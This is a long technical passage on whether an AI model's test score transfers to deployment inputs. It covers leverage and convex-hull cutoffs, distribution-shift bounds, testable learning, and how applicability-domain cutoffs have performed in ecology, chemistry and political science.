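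Source data and unlabelled target inputs are not always enough to tell whether reweighting will help. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that share both. Reweighting the source data before training lowers the classifier's target error from 1 to 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other.

### The interval that a cutoff supports

The earlier example, in which a diagnostic flagged 10% of prompts, is one case of a general interval. Let q, without an x, be the share of deployment inputs that a diagnostic flags, and let s be the model's score on the rest. Then

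(1 − q)s ≤ deployment score ≤ (1 − q)s + q.

The lower and upper bounds again correspond to failure and success on every flagged input. With q = 0.3 and s = 0.9, the deployment score is between 0.63 and 0.93. If the test score is 90%, the deployment score could be from 27 points lower to 3 points higher.

Without grades from customers, the analyst has to estimate s by reweighting the evaluation items, which assumes covariate shift among the unflagged inputs. A lower cutoff makes this assumption easier to defend, because it covers only inputs that closely resemble the test. But a lower cutoff also flags more inputs, which widens the interval, since its width is exactly q.

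The owner of the contract model needs a deployment score of at least 87%. When s is 0.9, the lower end of the interval reaches 87% only if the diagnostic flags no more than 3.3% of prompts. Proving that the score fails to transfer requires an upper end below 87%, so wrong answers to unflagged prompts, (1 − q)(1 − s), must make up more than 13% of all answers. When s is 0.9, they can't make up more than 10%, so failure can't be proved however many prompts the diagnostic flags. When s is 0.8 and q is 0.1, they make up 18%, and the score fails to transfer even if the model is right about every flagged prompt.

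This route can therefore prove failure only from the prompts that the diagnostic did not flag. For a given s, flagging more prompts raises the upper end of the interval and makes failure harder to prove.

The interval also depends on the score being bounded, here between 0 and 1. If the company measured the cost of each wrong answer in dollars, a single rare kind of prompt could change the average by any amount. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) proves that guarantees for numerical outcomes need some limit on the unseen labels, such as a bound on one of their higher moments.

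### Smoothness and a correct linear form

An analyst can narrow the interval by assuming that success changes gradually, for example that the chance of success changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each extra page, in both the test and deployment. If the model succeeds on 85% of 40-page contracts, it then succeeds on between 81% and 89% of 60-page contracts. For a 300-page lease the range is 33% to 100%, not much narrower than the 0% to 100% range without the assumption.

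The same reasoning works for whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. If the Wasserstein distance between the test's contract lengths and the customers' is 20 pages, the covariate-shift part of the gap is at most 20 × 0.2, or 4 points. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound of this kind on the worst-case loss for any shift within a given Wasserstein distance.

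The 0.2 is an assumption about contracts that the test doesn't contain. The analyst can check how quickly success changes between 5 and 40 pages, but the model may fail abruptly once a contract no longer fits into its input. Smoothness can also help establish failure, but only for prompts close to test items on which the model did badly, because the model might still succeed on more distant prompts.

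A linear model is a much stronger assumption. If marks follow y = Xβ + ε exactly, in the test and in deployment, the analyst can estimate β from the evaluation items and predict the average mark anywhere. Suppose that in the earlier test, with 50 contracts of 5 pages, 50 of 45 pages and a σ of 10 marks, the fitted line falls by half a mark per page, and that customers send only 65-page contracts. These contracts have a leverage of 0.05, above the 2p/n cutoff of 0.04. They are 40 pages longer than the test average, so the predicted gap is 20 marks, with a standard error of 2 and a 95% interval from 16 to 24. Under the linear model, the analyst has certified a large gap without grading any deployment inputs.

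If the fitted line were flat, the 65-page contracts would have the same leverage, but the interval for the gap would be roughly −4 to 4 marks. When the line slopes, the evidence of failure comes from the slope and the assumption that it continues, while leverage determines only the width of the interval.

Even when the relationship is exactly linear, test data can leave the predictions for some inputs undetermined. If every test contract is in English, the column of X that marks Portuguese contains only zeros, so its coefficient has no effect on the test predictions. More generally, Zhao states that if a model's scores are linear in fixed features, its scores on a set of example inputs determine its scores on new inputs exactly when each new feature vector is a linear combination of the example vectors. Zhao adds that perfectly recovered scores can still be inaccurate.

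### How leverage limits the bias

Real success rates are never exactly linear, so suppose instead that the true function is f(x) = x'β + δ(x), where the departure δ(x) is never larger than M in either direction. Leverage then gives a limit on the bias of a prediction. The prediction at a new input x_0 is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, Σ w_i y_i, where the weights are the entries of the vector w = X(X'X)^-1 x_0. The squares of the weights add up to the leverage h of x_0:

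Σ w_i² = x_0'(X'X)^-1 X'X (X'X)^-1 x_0 = x_0'(X'X)^-1 x_0 = h.

The linear part of f passes through the fit unchanged, so the bias is Σ w_i δ(x_i) − δ(x_0). Its size is at most M Σ|w_i| + M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ|w_i| is at most √(n Σ w_i²), which is √(nh). Therefore

|bias| ≤ M(1 + √(nh)).

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves a more general version, in which the observations can have unequal weights.

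Suppose a score predictor is off by at most 5 percentage points everywhere, so M = 0.05, and is fitted to 500 evaluation items. For an input with a leverage of 0.02, nh is 10 and the bias is at most 0.05 × (1 + 3.16), or about 0.21. Sampling error adds to this, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5√h, or 0.07, for pass/fail outcomes. Allowing two standard deviations, a predicted success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 95%.

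The factor √(nh) arises because least squares can combine small departures at many evaluation items into a large error at one new input. Lattimore and colleagues contrast this worst case with the average over new inputs from the same distribution as the fitted data, where the squared error is on the order of p/n + M², so the departures are not amplified. An analyst who checks a score predictor on held-out evaluation items measures this average error and may underestimate the error on customers' prompts.

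The analyst cannot check whether M holds at the new input, because the evaluation results contain information about δ(x_i) at the test items but none about δ(x_0). If M bounds the departures at the test items and M_0 bounds the departure at the new input, the bias is at most M√(nh) + M_0, and only the first term depends on leverage. In the test with contracts of 5 and 45 pages, a 25-page contract has the lowest possible leverage, 0.01, so √(nh) is 1 and the bias is at most M + M_0. If the model is poor at medium-length contracts, M_0 could be 0.5 or more, and no calculation on the lengths would show it.

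The bound M(1 + √(nh)) is an upper limit on the size of the bias, which can be zero at any leverage. A large value means the analyst cannot rule out a serious error in the prediction, but it is not evidence that the model does worse at that input than on the test.

### Bounds from the distance between distributions

Other theorems bound the gap by how much the input distribution has changed. The simplest uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under covariate shift the gap is Σ [p(x) − q(x)] s(x). This is largest when s(x) is 1 wherever p(x) exceeds q(x) and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation distance. The gap is therefore at most that distance in either direction.

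In the contract example, the share of long contracts rises from 20% to 70%, so the total variation distance is 0.5 and the gap is at most 50 points. The actual gap is 12.5 points, because the success rates on long and short contracts differ by only 25 points. If the two rates were equal, the gap would be zero even though the distance would still be 0.5.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of the bound that allows for conditional shift by adding a term for the difference between the two settings' labels. The paper also notes that finite samples do not allow an accurate estimate of the total variation distance for arbitrary distributions. For instance, almost every full-text prompt is unique, so the test questions and customers' prompts would seem not to overlap at all.

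Their better-known bound replaces total variation with a distance that the analyst can estimate. It concerns yes/no questions and a class H of possible classifiers, which has to include the model. Let e_S(h) and e_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the evaluation and in deployment. Let D be the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagree on evaluation inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. Disagreements between classifiers don't depend on the correct answers, so no labels are necessary for D. Finally, let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest combined error, and call that error λ = e_S(h*) + e_T(h*). Then

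e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D + λ.

The proof has three steps.

1. When h is wrong about a deployment input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the evaluation by at most D.
3. When h and h* disagree on an evaluation item, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

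Adding these up gives the bound, and swapping the two settings shows that the gap is at most D + λ in either direction. If D is 0.02 and λ is 0.01, the score transfers within the owner's 3 points.

With real data, the analyst has to add an allowance for estimating D from samples, and it can be very large. For linear classifiers with 10 features, at 95% confidence and with 1,000 inputs from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives an allowance of more than 100 percentage points, so the bound is useless. With a million inputs from each, the allowance is still about 7 points.

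A bigger obstacle is λ, because computing e_T(h*) requires correct answers to deployment inputs. In the example with odd and even multiples, D is close to zero and λ is close to 1. An analyst who sees only the inputs would find the two settings almost identical, even though the error rate rises from 0 to nearly 1. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, confirms that λ generally cannot be estimated without test labels.

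Stavropoulos improves the part of the bound that the analyst can observe. For each classifier f in H, he takes the rate at which h disagrees with f on deployment inputs and subtracts f's error rate on the labelled data. The analyst can compute the largest of these differences, which he calls the shift multiaccuracy error, without deployment labels. The deployment error of h is at most this quantity plus λ. The new bound can be tighter than the old one, but it still includes the same λ.

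All of these bounds are upper limits on the gap. A small distance between evaluation questions and production prompts, measured exactly, could therefore help to show that a score transfers if λ were known to be small, but a large distance would not show whether it does.

### Tests that accept or reject a whole set of inputs

Computing D can take exponential time even for simple classifiers, which led theorists to look for tests that are easier to run. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a framework in which an algorithm receives labelled training examples (here, the company's graded questions) and unlabelled test inputs (its customers' prompts). The algorithm then either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects and gives no answer. In the simplest case, where a single classifier from a known class gives the correct label in both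 settings, the algorithm must meet two conditions, each with high probability.

- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test inputs.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts.

Without the completeness requirement, an algorithm that always rejected would qualify. The framework makes no assumption about the distribution of test inputs, but the known efficient algorithms work only when the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

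Their main method compares moments, the averages of features and of products of features. It has the following steps.

1. Estimate all moments of the test inputs up to some degree k. For k = 2, these are the average of each feature, of its square, and of its product with each other feature.
2. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from the corresponding moment of the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels, and accept with a classifier that outputs the polynomial's sign.

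The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, and its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the training and test moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test inputs. The correct classifier must lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close to each other on average, but it need not be a polynomial itself.

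Comparing the full matrices of second moments is a stricter test than comparing average leverage. The second moments of the evaluation items are the entries of X'X/n. If customers' prompts have the same second moments, their average leverage is p/n, the same as for the evaluation items. But prompts can also have an average leverage of p/n when their second moments differ, for example because they are more spread out in one direction and less in another.

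When no classifier in the class is perfect in both settings, soundness guarantees an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a dependence on λ. Acceptance therefore certifies low error only if some classifier in the class does well in both settings, and that again depends on the unseen labels.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly that the framework gives no guarantee about the error after a rejection. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept when the distributions are equal but doesn't require it to accept otherwise, so it may reject after a harmless change. For example, if customers' contracts became twice as long and the model handled them just as well, the moments would differ and the test would reject. *Sandwiching Polynomials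 for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) notes a similar problem in testable learning without distribution shift, where the original tests may reject after even a small departure from the expected distribution.

Some later algorithms reject less often. Chandrasekaran and colleagues construct tests that accept a wide range of input distributions, including some far from the training distribution, as long as the distributions are neither too spread out nor too concentrated. The tests check only for changes that matter to the classifier being tested, such as an unusual number of inputs near its decision boundary. This reduces false alarms, but a rejection still does not prove that the error is high.

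PQ learning, a related framework, flags individual inputs, more like a leverage cutoff. The algorithm may flag at most a share ε of the training distribution, and the chance that a test input is both unflagged and misclassified must also be at most ε. It may flag any number of test inputs. If it flags 30% of them and ε is 0.05, the classifier's accuracy is between 65% and 100%, because the guarantee does not cover the flagged inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole test sets, if it works for every training distribution, can be turned into one that flags single inputs. It also shows that, under standard hardness assumptions, no such algorithm exists even for linear classifiers, so efficient algorithms need some assumption about the training inputs.

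The results for neural networks date from 2025, when Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the framework from classification to numerical predictions, using root-mean-square error. If their algorithm accepts, the error on the test inputs is at most the best training error in the class, plus λ, plus ε. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, provided the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their moments. For deeper networks with more general activations, the exponent in the running-time bound doubles with each layer, which makes the method far from feasible for large language models.

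A score predictor can be a small network, so the company could apply the theorem to that instead. The guarantee would still be weak for pass/fail grades. Suppose nothing shifts between evaluation and deployment, and the model has exactly a 90% chance of success on every input, so the gap is zero. The best possible predictor always outputs 0.9, and its root-mean-square error is 0.3. The best training error is then 0.3 and λ is 0.6, so acceptance guarantees only that the error is at most 0.9 + ε, when no prediction can be off by more than 1.

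## How the cutoffs have performed in ecology, chemistry and political science

No theorem guarantees that a flagged prediction is wrong, but a cutoff could still be a good guide if models usually do worse on unusual inputs. Ecologists, chemists and political scientists have used such cutoffs for years, sometimes on problems where the true outcome is known or can be measured later. In those cases, we can tell whether the flagged predictions were worse, if someone made the comparison.

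### Simulated animals and real seals

Conn and colleagues count marine mammals for the US government, but their surveys cover only part of the area they need a total for. They use the term "generalised independent variable hull" for the locations that their largest-variance rule doesn't flag.

They first tested it on simulated animals, whose true numbers they knew. In each of 100 simulations, they scattered animals over a grid of 900 cells according to three habitat variables. They then surveyed part of 45 cells and fitted three kinds of regression to the counts, using only two of the three variables. One version of the survey spread the 45 cells evenly over the grid, while the other, a convenience sample, took most of them from near an imaginary base in the middle.

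With the convenience sample, two of the three regressions overestimated the total by about 30% on average. When Conn and colleagues counted only the animals in cells inside the hull, the average error was close to zero, with a slight tendency to underestimate. In one simulated landscape, the estimate was 57% too high for the whole grid and 16% too high for the cells inside the hull.

The flagged cells contained most of the error. Much of this success comes from modelling counts on a log scale, where a bad extrapolation can produce an enormous overestimate. The variance rule catches this kind of error best. A score predictor cannot make such large overestimates, because a predicted success rate cannot exceed 100%.

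Conn and colleagues point out that leaving out the flagged cells also means the estimate no longer covers the whole study area and may be hard to compare from year to year. Similarly, an owner who drops flagged prompts gets a score only for the rest of her traffic.

The real data came from ten flights over the Bering Sea in April 2012, on which cameras photographed ribbon seals on the ice. Two of the three regressions predicted implausibly many seals along the southern edge of the study area, mostly in cells outside the hull. Many of those cells were open water, where the surveyors would have counted no seals. Conn and colleagues therefore added artificial counts of zero in cells with almost no ice and fitted the models again.

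The new estimates for the whole area ranged from about 64,000 to 92,000 seals, depending on the model. For cells inside the hull under all three models, they ranged from about 53,000 to 59,000. Nobody knows the true number, so this comparison shows only that the models agree better where they have data. Three regressions fitted to the same counts could agree and all be wrong. The hull flagged the suspicious cells, but concluding that the predictions there were too high required knowledge of seals and sea ice.

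### Four cutoffs for the same lakes

Bartley and colleagues analysed 8,910 lakes in the Midwest and Northeast of the United States. Their joint model predicts four measures of water quality (nitrogen, phosphorus, chlorophyll and clarity) from features such as depth, elevation and the share of farmland around the lake. Many lakes lack some or all of these measurements, especially nitrogen. The researchers wanted to fill the gaps and identify which predictions were extrapolations.

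The lake study compared the trace and the determinant of each lake's predictive covariance matrix with four cutoffs. The leverage-informed cutoff is the largest value among the sampled lakes, excluding those with unusually influential features. For nitrogen alone, the study used the variance of the nitrogen prediction given whatever else was known about the lake.

| Cutoff | Lakes flagged, trace | Lakes flagged, determinant | Lakes flagged, nitrogen only (of 5,031) |
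|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leverage-informed maximum | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 9 | 8 | 73 |
| 95th percentile | 33 | 37 | 386 |

For the same model and lakes, using the maximum as the cutoff flags none of the 5,031 nitrogen predictions as extrapolations, while using the 95th percentile flags 386, or 7.7%. That is not far above the 5% or so that the 95th percentile would flag if the lakes came from the same source as the sampled ones.

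Bartley and colleagues recommend trying several cutoffs, and they use a decision tree to describe the flagged lakes. For the joint predictions, these tend to have more than 26 kilometres of shoreline and sit at elevations above 279 metres. Few of them have an extreme value on any single feature, so the flags mostly mark unusual combinations of features. This helps in deciding where to sample next.

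The study did not test whether the model predicts flagged lakes worse than others. One way to test this would be to hide the nitrogen measurements of some sampled lakes, refit the model, apply the cutoff to those lakes, and compare the prediction errors for flagged and unflagged ones. Without such a test, the counts in the table are about claim 1, that an input is unlike the data, and claim 2, that its prediction is imprecise. The simulations that Ash and colleagues ran for their JMP software also don't measure prediction error. They measure how often the software flags combinations of features that are improbable under the simulated distribution.

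### Applicability domains and the Williams plot

Chemists have the most experience with these cutoffs, partly because regulators ask for them. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a compound, such as toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. The model's applicability domain, another term for its supported region, is the set of compounds for which its developers consider its predictions reliable.

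In November 2004 the OECD adopted five principles for validating QSARs, the third of which requires "a defined domain of applicability". *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) explains that REACH, the EU chemicals law in force since 2007, lets companies submit QSAR predictions where experimental data are lacking, provided they can justify the model's validity. According to *QSAR Models for Climate Impact Assessment*, guidance from the European Chemicals Agency treats predictions outside the domain as unreliable and unfit to support regulatory decisions. This rule sets the burden of proof and does not establish that such predictions are wrong.

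The principles do not prescribe a method, and not everyone follows them. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* examined models of chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones and found no explicit domain for 32 of the models, about 37%.

The Williams plot is a common way to present the domain. It shows each compound's leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised residual, the prediction error divided by a standard deviation, on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks the warning leverage, usually 3p/n, and horizontal lines mark residuals of plus and minus 3. A compound to the right of the vertical line has an unusual structure, and one outside the horizontal lines has a badly wrong prediction.

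The plot therefore directly tests whether leverage identifies bad predictions, but only for compounds with a measured property, because a new compound has a leverage but no residual. For new compounds, chemists can use the Insubria graph, which *An integrated quantitative structure and mechanism of action-activity relationship model* describes. The graph replaces the residual with the predicted value, so it shows which predictions are extrapolations but not which are wrong.

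Many Williams plots contain too few compounds to test the cutoffs well. *2D-QSAR-guided design of potent carbamate-based inhibitors of acetylcholinesterase*, from 2025, has 25 training compounds, 7 test compounds and a warning leverage of 0.48. At that leverage, a training compound's own measurement supplies nearly half of its fitted value. No compound crossed any of the cutoff lines, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model is reliable for new compounds. But the plot contains no new compounds, and it has no flagged compounds to compare with the unflagged ones.

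*Computational design and evaluation of tacrine-based carbamate derivatives as acetylcholinesterase inhibitors*, a 2026 study of 27 compounds, reports a warning leverage of 0.42, and every compound falls below it. The one badly wrong prediction, with a residual slightly beyond −3, was for a test compound inside the domain.

### Errors inside and outside the domain

Larger studies report the error on each side of the boundary. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (2026) tests a model that predicts how readily a compound passes from the blood into the brain, on a log scale where one unit is a factor of ten. The root-mean-square error was 0.435 for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for the 13 outside it. Taken alone, this difference seems to give strong support for leverage.

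However, only nine of the 13 exceeded the leverage cutoff of 0.166. The study placed the other four outside the domain only because their residuals were beyond 3. Their errors were large by definition, so they are not evidence that the domain predicts errors.

The published figures allow a rough correction. If the residuals were standardised by their standard deviation on the test set, 0.473, each of the four predictions was off by at least 1.42 units, and together they account for at least two-thirds of the squared error outside the domain. That leaves the nine high-leverage compounds with a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.66, compared with at least 0.47 for the other 203. Leverage may still be informative, but the difference shrinks from 0.53 to at most 0.19 and rests on nine compounds. The leverage values also come from a linear regression, although the model that made the predictions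 is an ensemble of decision trees.

Sahigara and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining the domain from the compounds' features alone. They tested two existing models of how strongly a chemical accumulates in living tissue, each with five features and 378 training compounds. The test compounds were 95 set aside at random from the same collection and 108 from a different one. The table gives the root-mean-square error outside the domain minus the error inside it, with the number of compounds flagged as outside in brackets. A negative figure means the model predicted the flagged compounds better.

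| Model and test set | Mahalanobis distance | Convex hull | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2, same collection (95) | −0.17 (6) | −0.05 (22) | 0.16 (29) |
| Model 2, other collection (108) | 0.16 (5) | 0.37 (31) | 0.37 (46) |
| Model 5, same collection (95) | −0.33 (5) | 0.05 (16) | 0.06 (28) |
| Model 5, other collection (108) | −0.28 (6) | 0.05 (21) | 0.46 (47) |

The cutoff for Mahalanobis distance, which is related to leverage, was the 95th percentile of the training compounds' distances. In three of the four comparisons, the model did better on the compounds that this cutoff flagged. The cutoff flagged only five or six compounds each time, so that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a flag means a bad prediction. The density method flags compounds in thinly populated regions. The model had larger errors on those compounds in every comparison, but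 the method flagged between 30% and 44% of the compounds.

Lowering the cutoff for the Mahalanobis distance did not help it identify compounds that the model predicted poorly. For Model 2, the most lenient rules flagged none of the 95 compounds, and the strictest flagged 21, which the model predicted slightly better than the rest. Sahigara and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is sufficient in all cases and recommend comparing several.

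*Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions* reports somewhat better results for leverage on four datasets of reaction rates and equilibria. The benchmark first checks whether the atoms and bonds that change in a reaction, together with their immediate neighbours, match any reaction in the training data. This check alone flagged 2 to 7% of reactions, whose root-mean-square error was 0.51 to 1.59 units higher than that of the rest. Adding a leverage cutoff raised the flagged share to between 5 and 9%. Flagged reactions still had larger errors on average, but in three of the four datasets the difference was smaller than with the check alone.

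The same study includes a harder test on 105 reactions from outside the training data. A random forest predicted almost the same wrong rate for every reaction in one group, all of which contained an unfamiliar chemical fragment. The variance between the forest's trees flagged none of these reactions, probably because the trees made similar wrong predictions. The chemical check flagged them all, and the error on the remaining 74% of reactions was 0.64, compared with 0.84 for the full set.

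A Gaussian process, whose predictive variance grows with distance from the training data, behaved very differently. Its variance and the chemical check together flagged 83% of the reactions, and the error on the rest was only 0.17. The flags were right, since the model had returned the same value for nearly all the flagged reactions. Both models had the same training data, so whether predictive variance reveals a failure depends on how the model behaves on inputs far from that data.

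### When distance and error go together

Recent studies often replace the in-or-out boundary with a graded measure of similarity. *ToxLens* (2026) divides test compounds into four equal groups by their similarity to the closest training compound. It measures accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random toxic compound above a random harmless one. Averaged over several kinds of toxicity, this chance rises from 77% in the least similar group to 86% in the most similar. For one kind it rises from 71% to 96%, and for another it hardly changes. The paper describes the result as an association across the whole panel, not a rule for single molecules.

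A model's error on a case can be only weakly related to how similar that case is to the examples it was given. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) tests language models that predict a molecule's properties from examples in the prompt and state how uncertain they are. With 30 examples, the median rank correlation between the error on a molecule and its similarity to the examples is −0.21, where −1 would mean that error always falls as similarity rises. With the largest number of examples, it is −0.12. The stated uncertainty follows similarity much more closely, at −0.56 and −0.49 respectively. For a Gaussian process, which computes its uncertainty from similarity, the figures are −0.97 and −0.89. Similarity therefore almost determines the Gaussian process's predictive variance, while the errors of the models in the study depend mostly on other factors.

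Uncertainty estimates can do better if they are trained on outcomes. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) trains a model to predict a property and the variance of its prediction. The estimated uncertainty has a rank correlation of 0.70 with the actual error, and most of the largest errors fall outside the domain. One of the best methods in the reactions benchmark was a classifier trained to recognise reactions that the model had predicted badly in cross-validation. The contract company could similarly train a classifier on its failed test questions, but the classifier would learn only about the kinds of failure that occur in the test.

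Uncertainty estimates can also get worse with distance from the training data. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) finds that more distant materials tend to have both larger errors and less reliable error bars. Predictive variance would then be least reliable where an analyst depends on it most. *Polymer Genome in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark of nine uncertainty methods on four polymer properties. Ensembles were generally robust on familiar polymers, but other methods sometimes did better on unfamiliar ones, and no method was best throughout.

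The way people use these domains makes their record harder to assess. In the study of work functions, a flagged material automatically gets low priority for compute-intensive follow-up calculations. This is a sensible way to allocate computing time, but it means researchers seldom learn whether the flagged predictions were wrong.

### Counterfactuals about history

King and Zeng developed their convex hull test for political scientists who ask what would have happened if a government or international body had acted differently. In a companion article, *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), they applied it to Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's study of United Nations peacebuilding after 124 civil wars. To estimate the effect of a UN operation, a regression has to predict how wars with an operation would have turned out without one, and vice versa. All of these counterfactuals lay outside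 the hull of the observed wars. When King and Zeng added one interaction term to the regression, it fitted the observed wars about equally well, but its predictions for the counterfactuals changed greatly.

This is good evidence that the answers depended on the choice of model, which is a form of claim 2. But it cannot be evidence that the original predictions were wrong, because nobody can observe how the same war would have ended under the other policy.

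Hull membership can be too strict a test, since a case just outside the hull may still have many similar cases nearby. In the tissue-accumulation models, 17% to 29% of the compounds fell outside the hull, some of them very close to the training data. In three of the four comparisons, the errors inside and outside the hull differed by about 0.05 or less. Discarding every prediction outside the hull would have thrown out many good ones.

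The reply is that the hull test was meant only to find cases where the answer depends on the choice of model, not to find wrong predictions. King and Zeng's supplementary measure, Gower's distance, can also distinguish a case just outside the hull with many close neighbours from one far from all the data. *Assessing cetacean surveys throughout the Mediterranean Sea* uses the same two measures to map where surveys of whales and dolphins leave gaps. The mapping required only the survey locations and environmental data, not a fitted model or animal counts.

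A historian may have to leave a case outside the hull undecided, but the owner of the contract model can have a lawyer grade the answers her customers received, because those answers still exist.

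## Applying the cutoffs to language-model features

Sahigara and colleagues had 378 training compounds with five features each, so inverting X'X was easy. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, while many evaluation sets have only hundreds of items. Di Cicco's probe, for example, used 2,560 coordinates and 444 programming tasks. When X has more columns than rows, X'X has no inverse, so the formula for leverage can't be used.

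A pseudo-inverse, which inverts X'X only along directions in which the data vary, does not solve the problem. With so many columns, the regression can usually match every outcome exactly, which gives every fitted item a leverage of 1. For a new input, the pseudo-inverse drops any part of x in a direction absent from the evaluation set. If all the test contracts are in English, a Portuguese contract gets no extra leverage for its language.

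### Ridge leverage and dimension reduction

Ridge leverage adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of X'X, which makes the matrix invertible:

h_λ(x) = x'(X'X + λI)^-1 x.

Let v_1, v_2, ... be the principal directions of the data, and let s_j² be the sum of squares of the evaluation items along v_j. Then

h_λ(x) = Σ (v_j'x)²/(s_j² + λ).

λ has little effect along directions where the items vary widely, because s_j² is much larger than λ there, but it dominates where they hardly vary. Suppose a prompt extends 3 units along a direction with s_j² = 1. That direction adds 9 to the prompt's ordinary leverage, but with λ = 100 it adds only 9/101, or about 0.09, to its ridge leverage. A direction absent from the evaluation set would add almost the same amount, 9/100. With λ = 1, the two contributions would be 4.5 and 9. When λ is large, ridge leverage therefore barely distinguishes a rare direction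 from an absent one, and the analyst's choice of λ can determine whether the prompt exceeds a cutoff.

The alternative is to reduce the number of dimensions first, for instance by keeping only the 50 principal directions in which the evaluation items vary most. Ordinary leverage then works again, but it can't detect a prompt that is unusual only in the discarded directions. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes an image-model detector that instead measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions.

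### Why the largest-leverage rule fails without any shift

Even when X'X has an inverse, the usual cutoffs can fail badly. Take 1,000 evaluation items with 500 Gaussian features, mean zero and no intercept. The fitted items have an average leverage of p/n, or 0.5. For a new input from the same distribution, the average is the trace of the features' covariance matrix times the expected value of (X'X)^-1. For Gaussian features, that expected value is the inverse covariance matrix divided by n − p − 1, so the average leverage is

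p/(n − p − 1) = 500/499 ≈ 1.0.

The new inputs are no more unusual than the fitted ones. Their leverage is higher because each fitted item contributes to X'X, which lowers its own leverage, and a new input does not. The leave-one-out formula h/(1 − h) gives the same answer, since a fitted item with leverage 0.5 would have leverage 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 if it were left out of the fit.

With so many features, leverages also cluster tightly around their averages. The standard deviation is about 0.02 for fitted items and 0.09 for new inputs, so the leverages of the two groups hardly overlap.

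| Cutoff | Leverage | Share of new inputs from the same source that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of fitted items | 0.54 | practically all |
| Largest fitted leverage | about 0.57 | practically all |
| 2p/n | 1.0 | about half |
| Chosen for a 5% rate | 1.16 | 5% |
| 3p/n | 1.5 | practically none |

The largest-leverage rule would flag nearly all customers' prompts, but it would also flag nearly all of a fresh sample of evaluation questions. The flags therefore don't show that the evaluation set is badly unrepresentative, though an owner who applied the rule only to customers' prompts might conclude that it is.

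### Calibrating the cutoff on held-out items

Setting the cutoff with items left out of the fit fixes the problem. The analyst holds out m evaluation items, computes X'X from the rest, and uses it to calculate the leverage of each held-out item. For a false-alarm rate of α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest of these leverages, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up.

With 199 held-out items and α = 5%, k is 190. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the held-out items, its leverage is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the joint ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 190th held-out value is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%. This argument, the basis of conformal prediction, does not require Gaussian features or a minimum ratio of items to coordinates. It also holds for ridge leverage, Mahalanobis distance or any other score the analyst fixes beforehand.

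The 5% is an average over possible sets of held-out items. For one particular set of 199, the actual rate is usually between about 2% and 8%. Holding items out also makes the fit worse. In the example, removing 199 of the 1,000 items raises the average leverage of a new input from 1.0 to 500/300, or about 1.7. An analyst who needs every item for the fit could instead compute h/(1 − h), the item's leave-one-out leverage, for each one and take the 95th percentile. This also gives 1.16 in the example, but the exact ranking argument no longer applies because the leave-one-out fits share most of their data.

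The guarantee fails if the held-out items resemble the fitted ones more closely than a fresh item would. Many evaluation sets contain families of questions written from the same template. If a family is split between the fitted and held-out items, the held-out leverages will be too low and the cutoff will flag too many new inputs. Holding out whole families avoids this.

Even a perfectly calibrated cutoff supports only claim 1, that a prompt is unlike the evaluation items.

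### Hulls in many dimensions

The convex hull test has the same problem, but more severely. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when there are more coordinates than data points, a new point will almost never fall in the hull, which makes the test useless. The hull of 1,000 items has at most 999 dimensions, so it has no volume in a 2,560-dimensional space.

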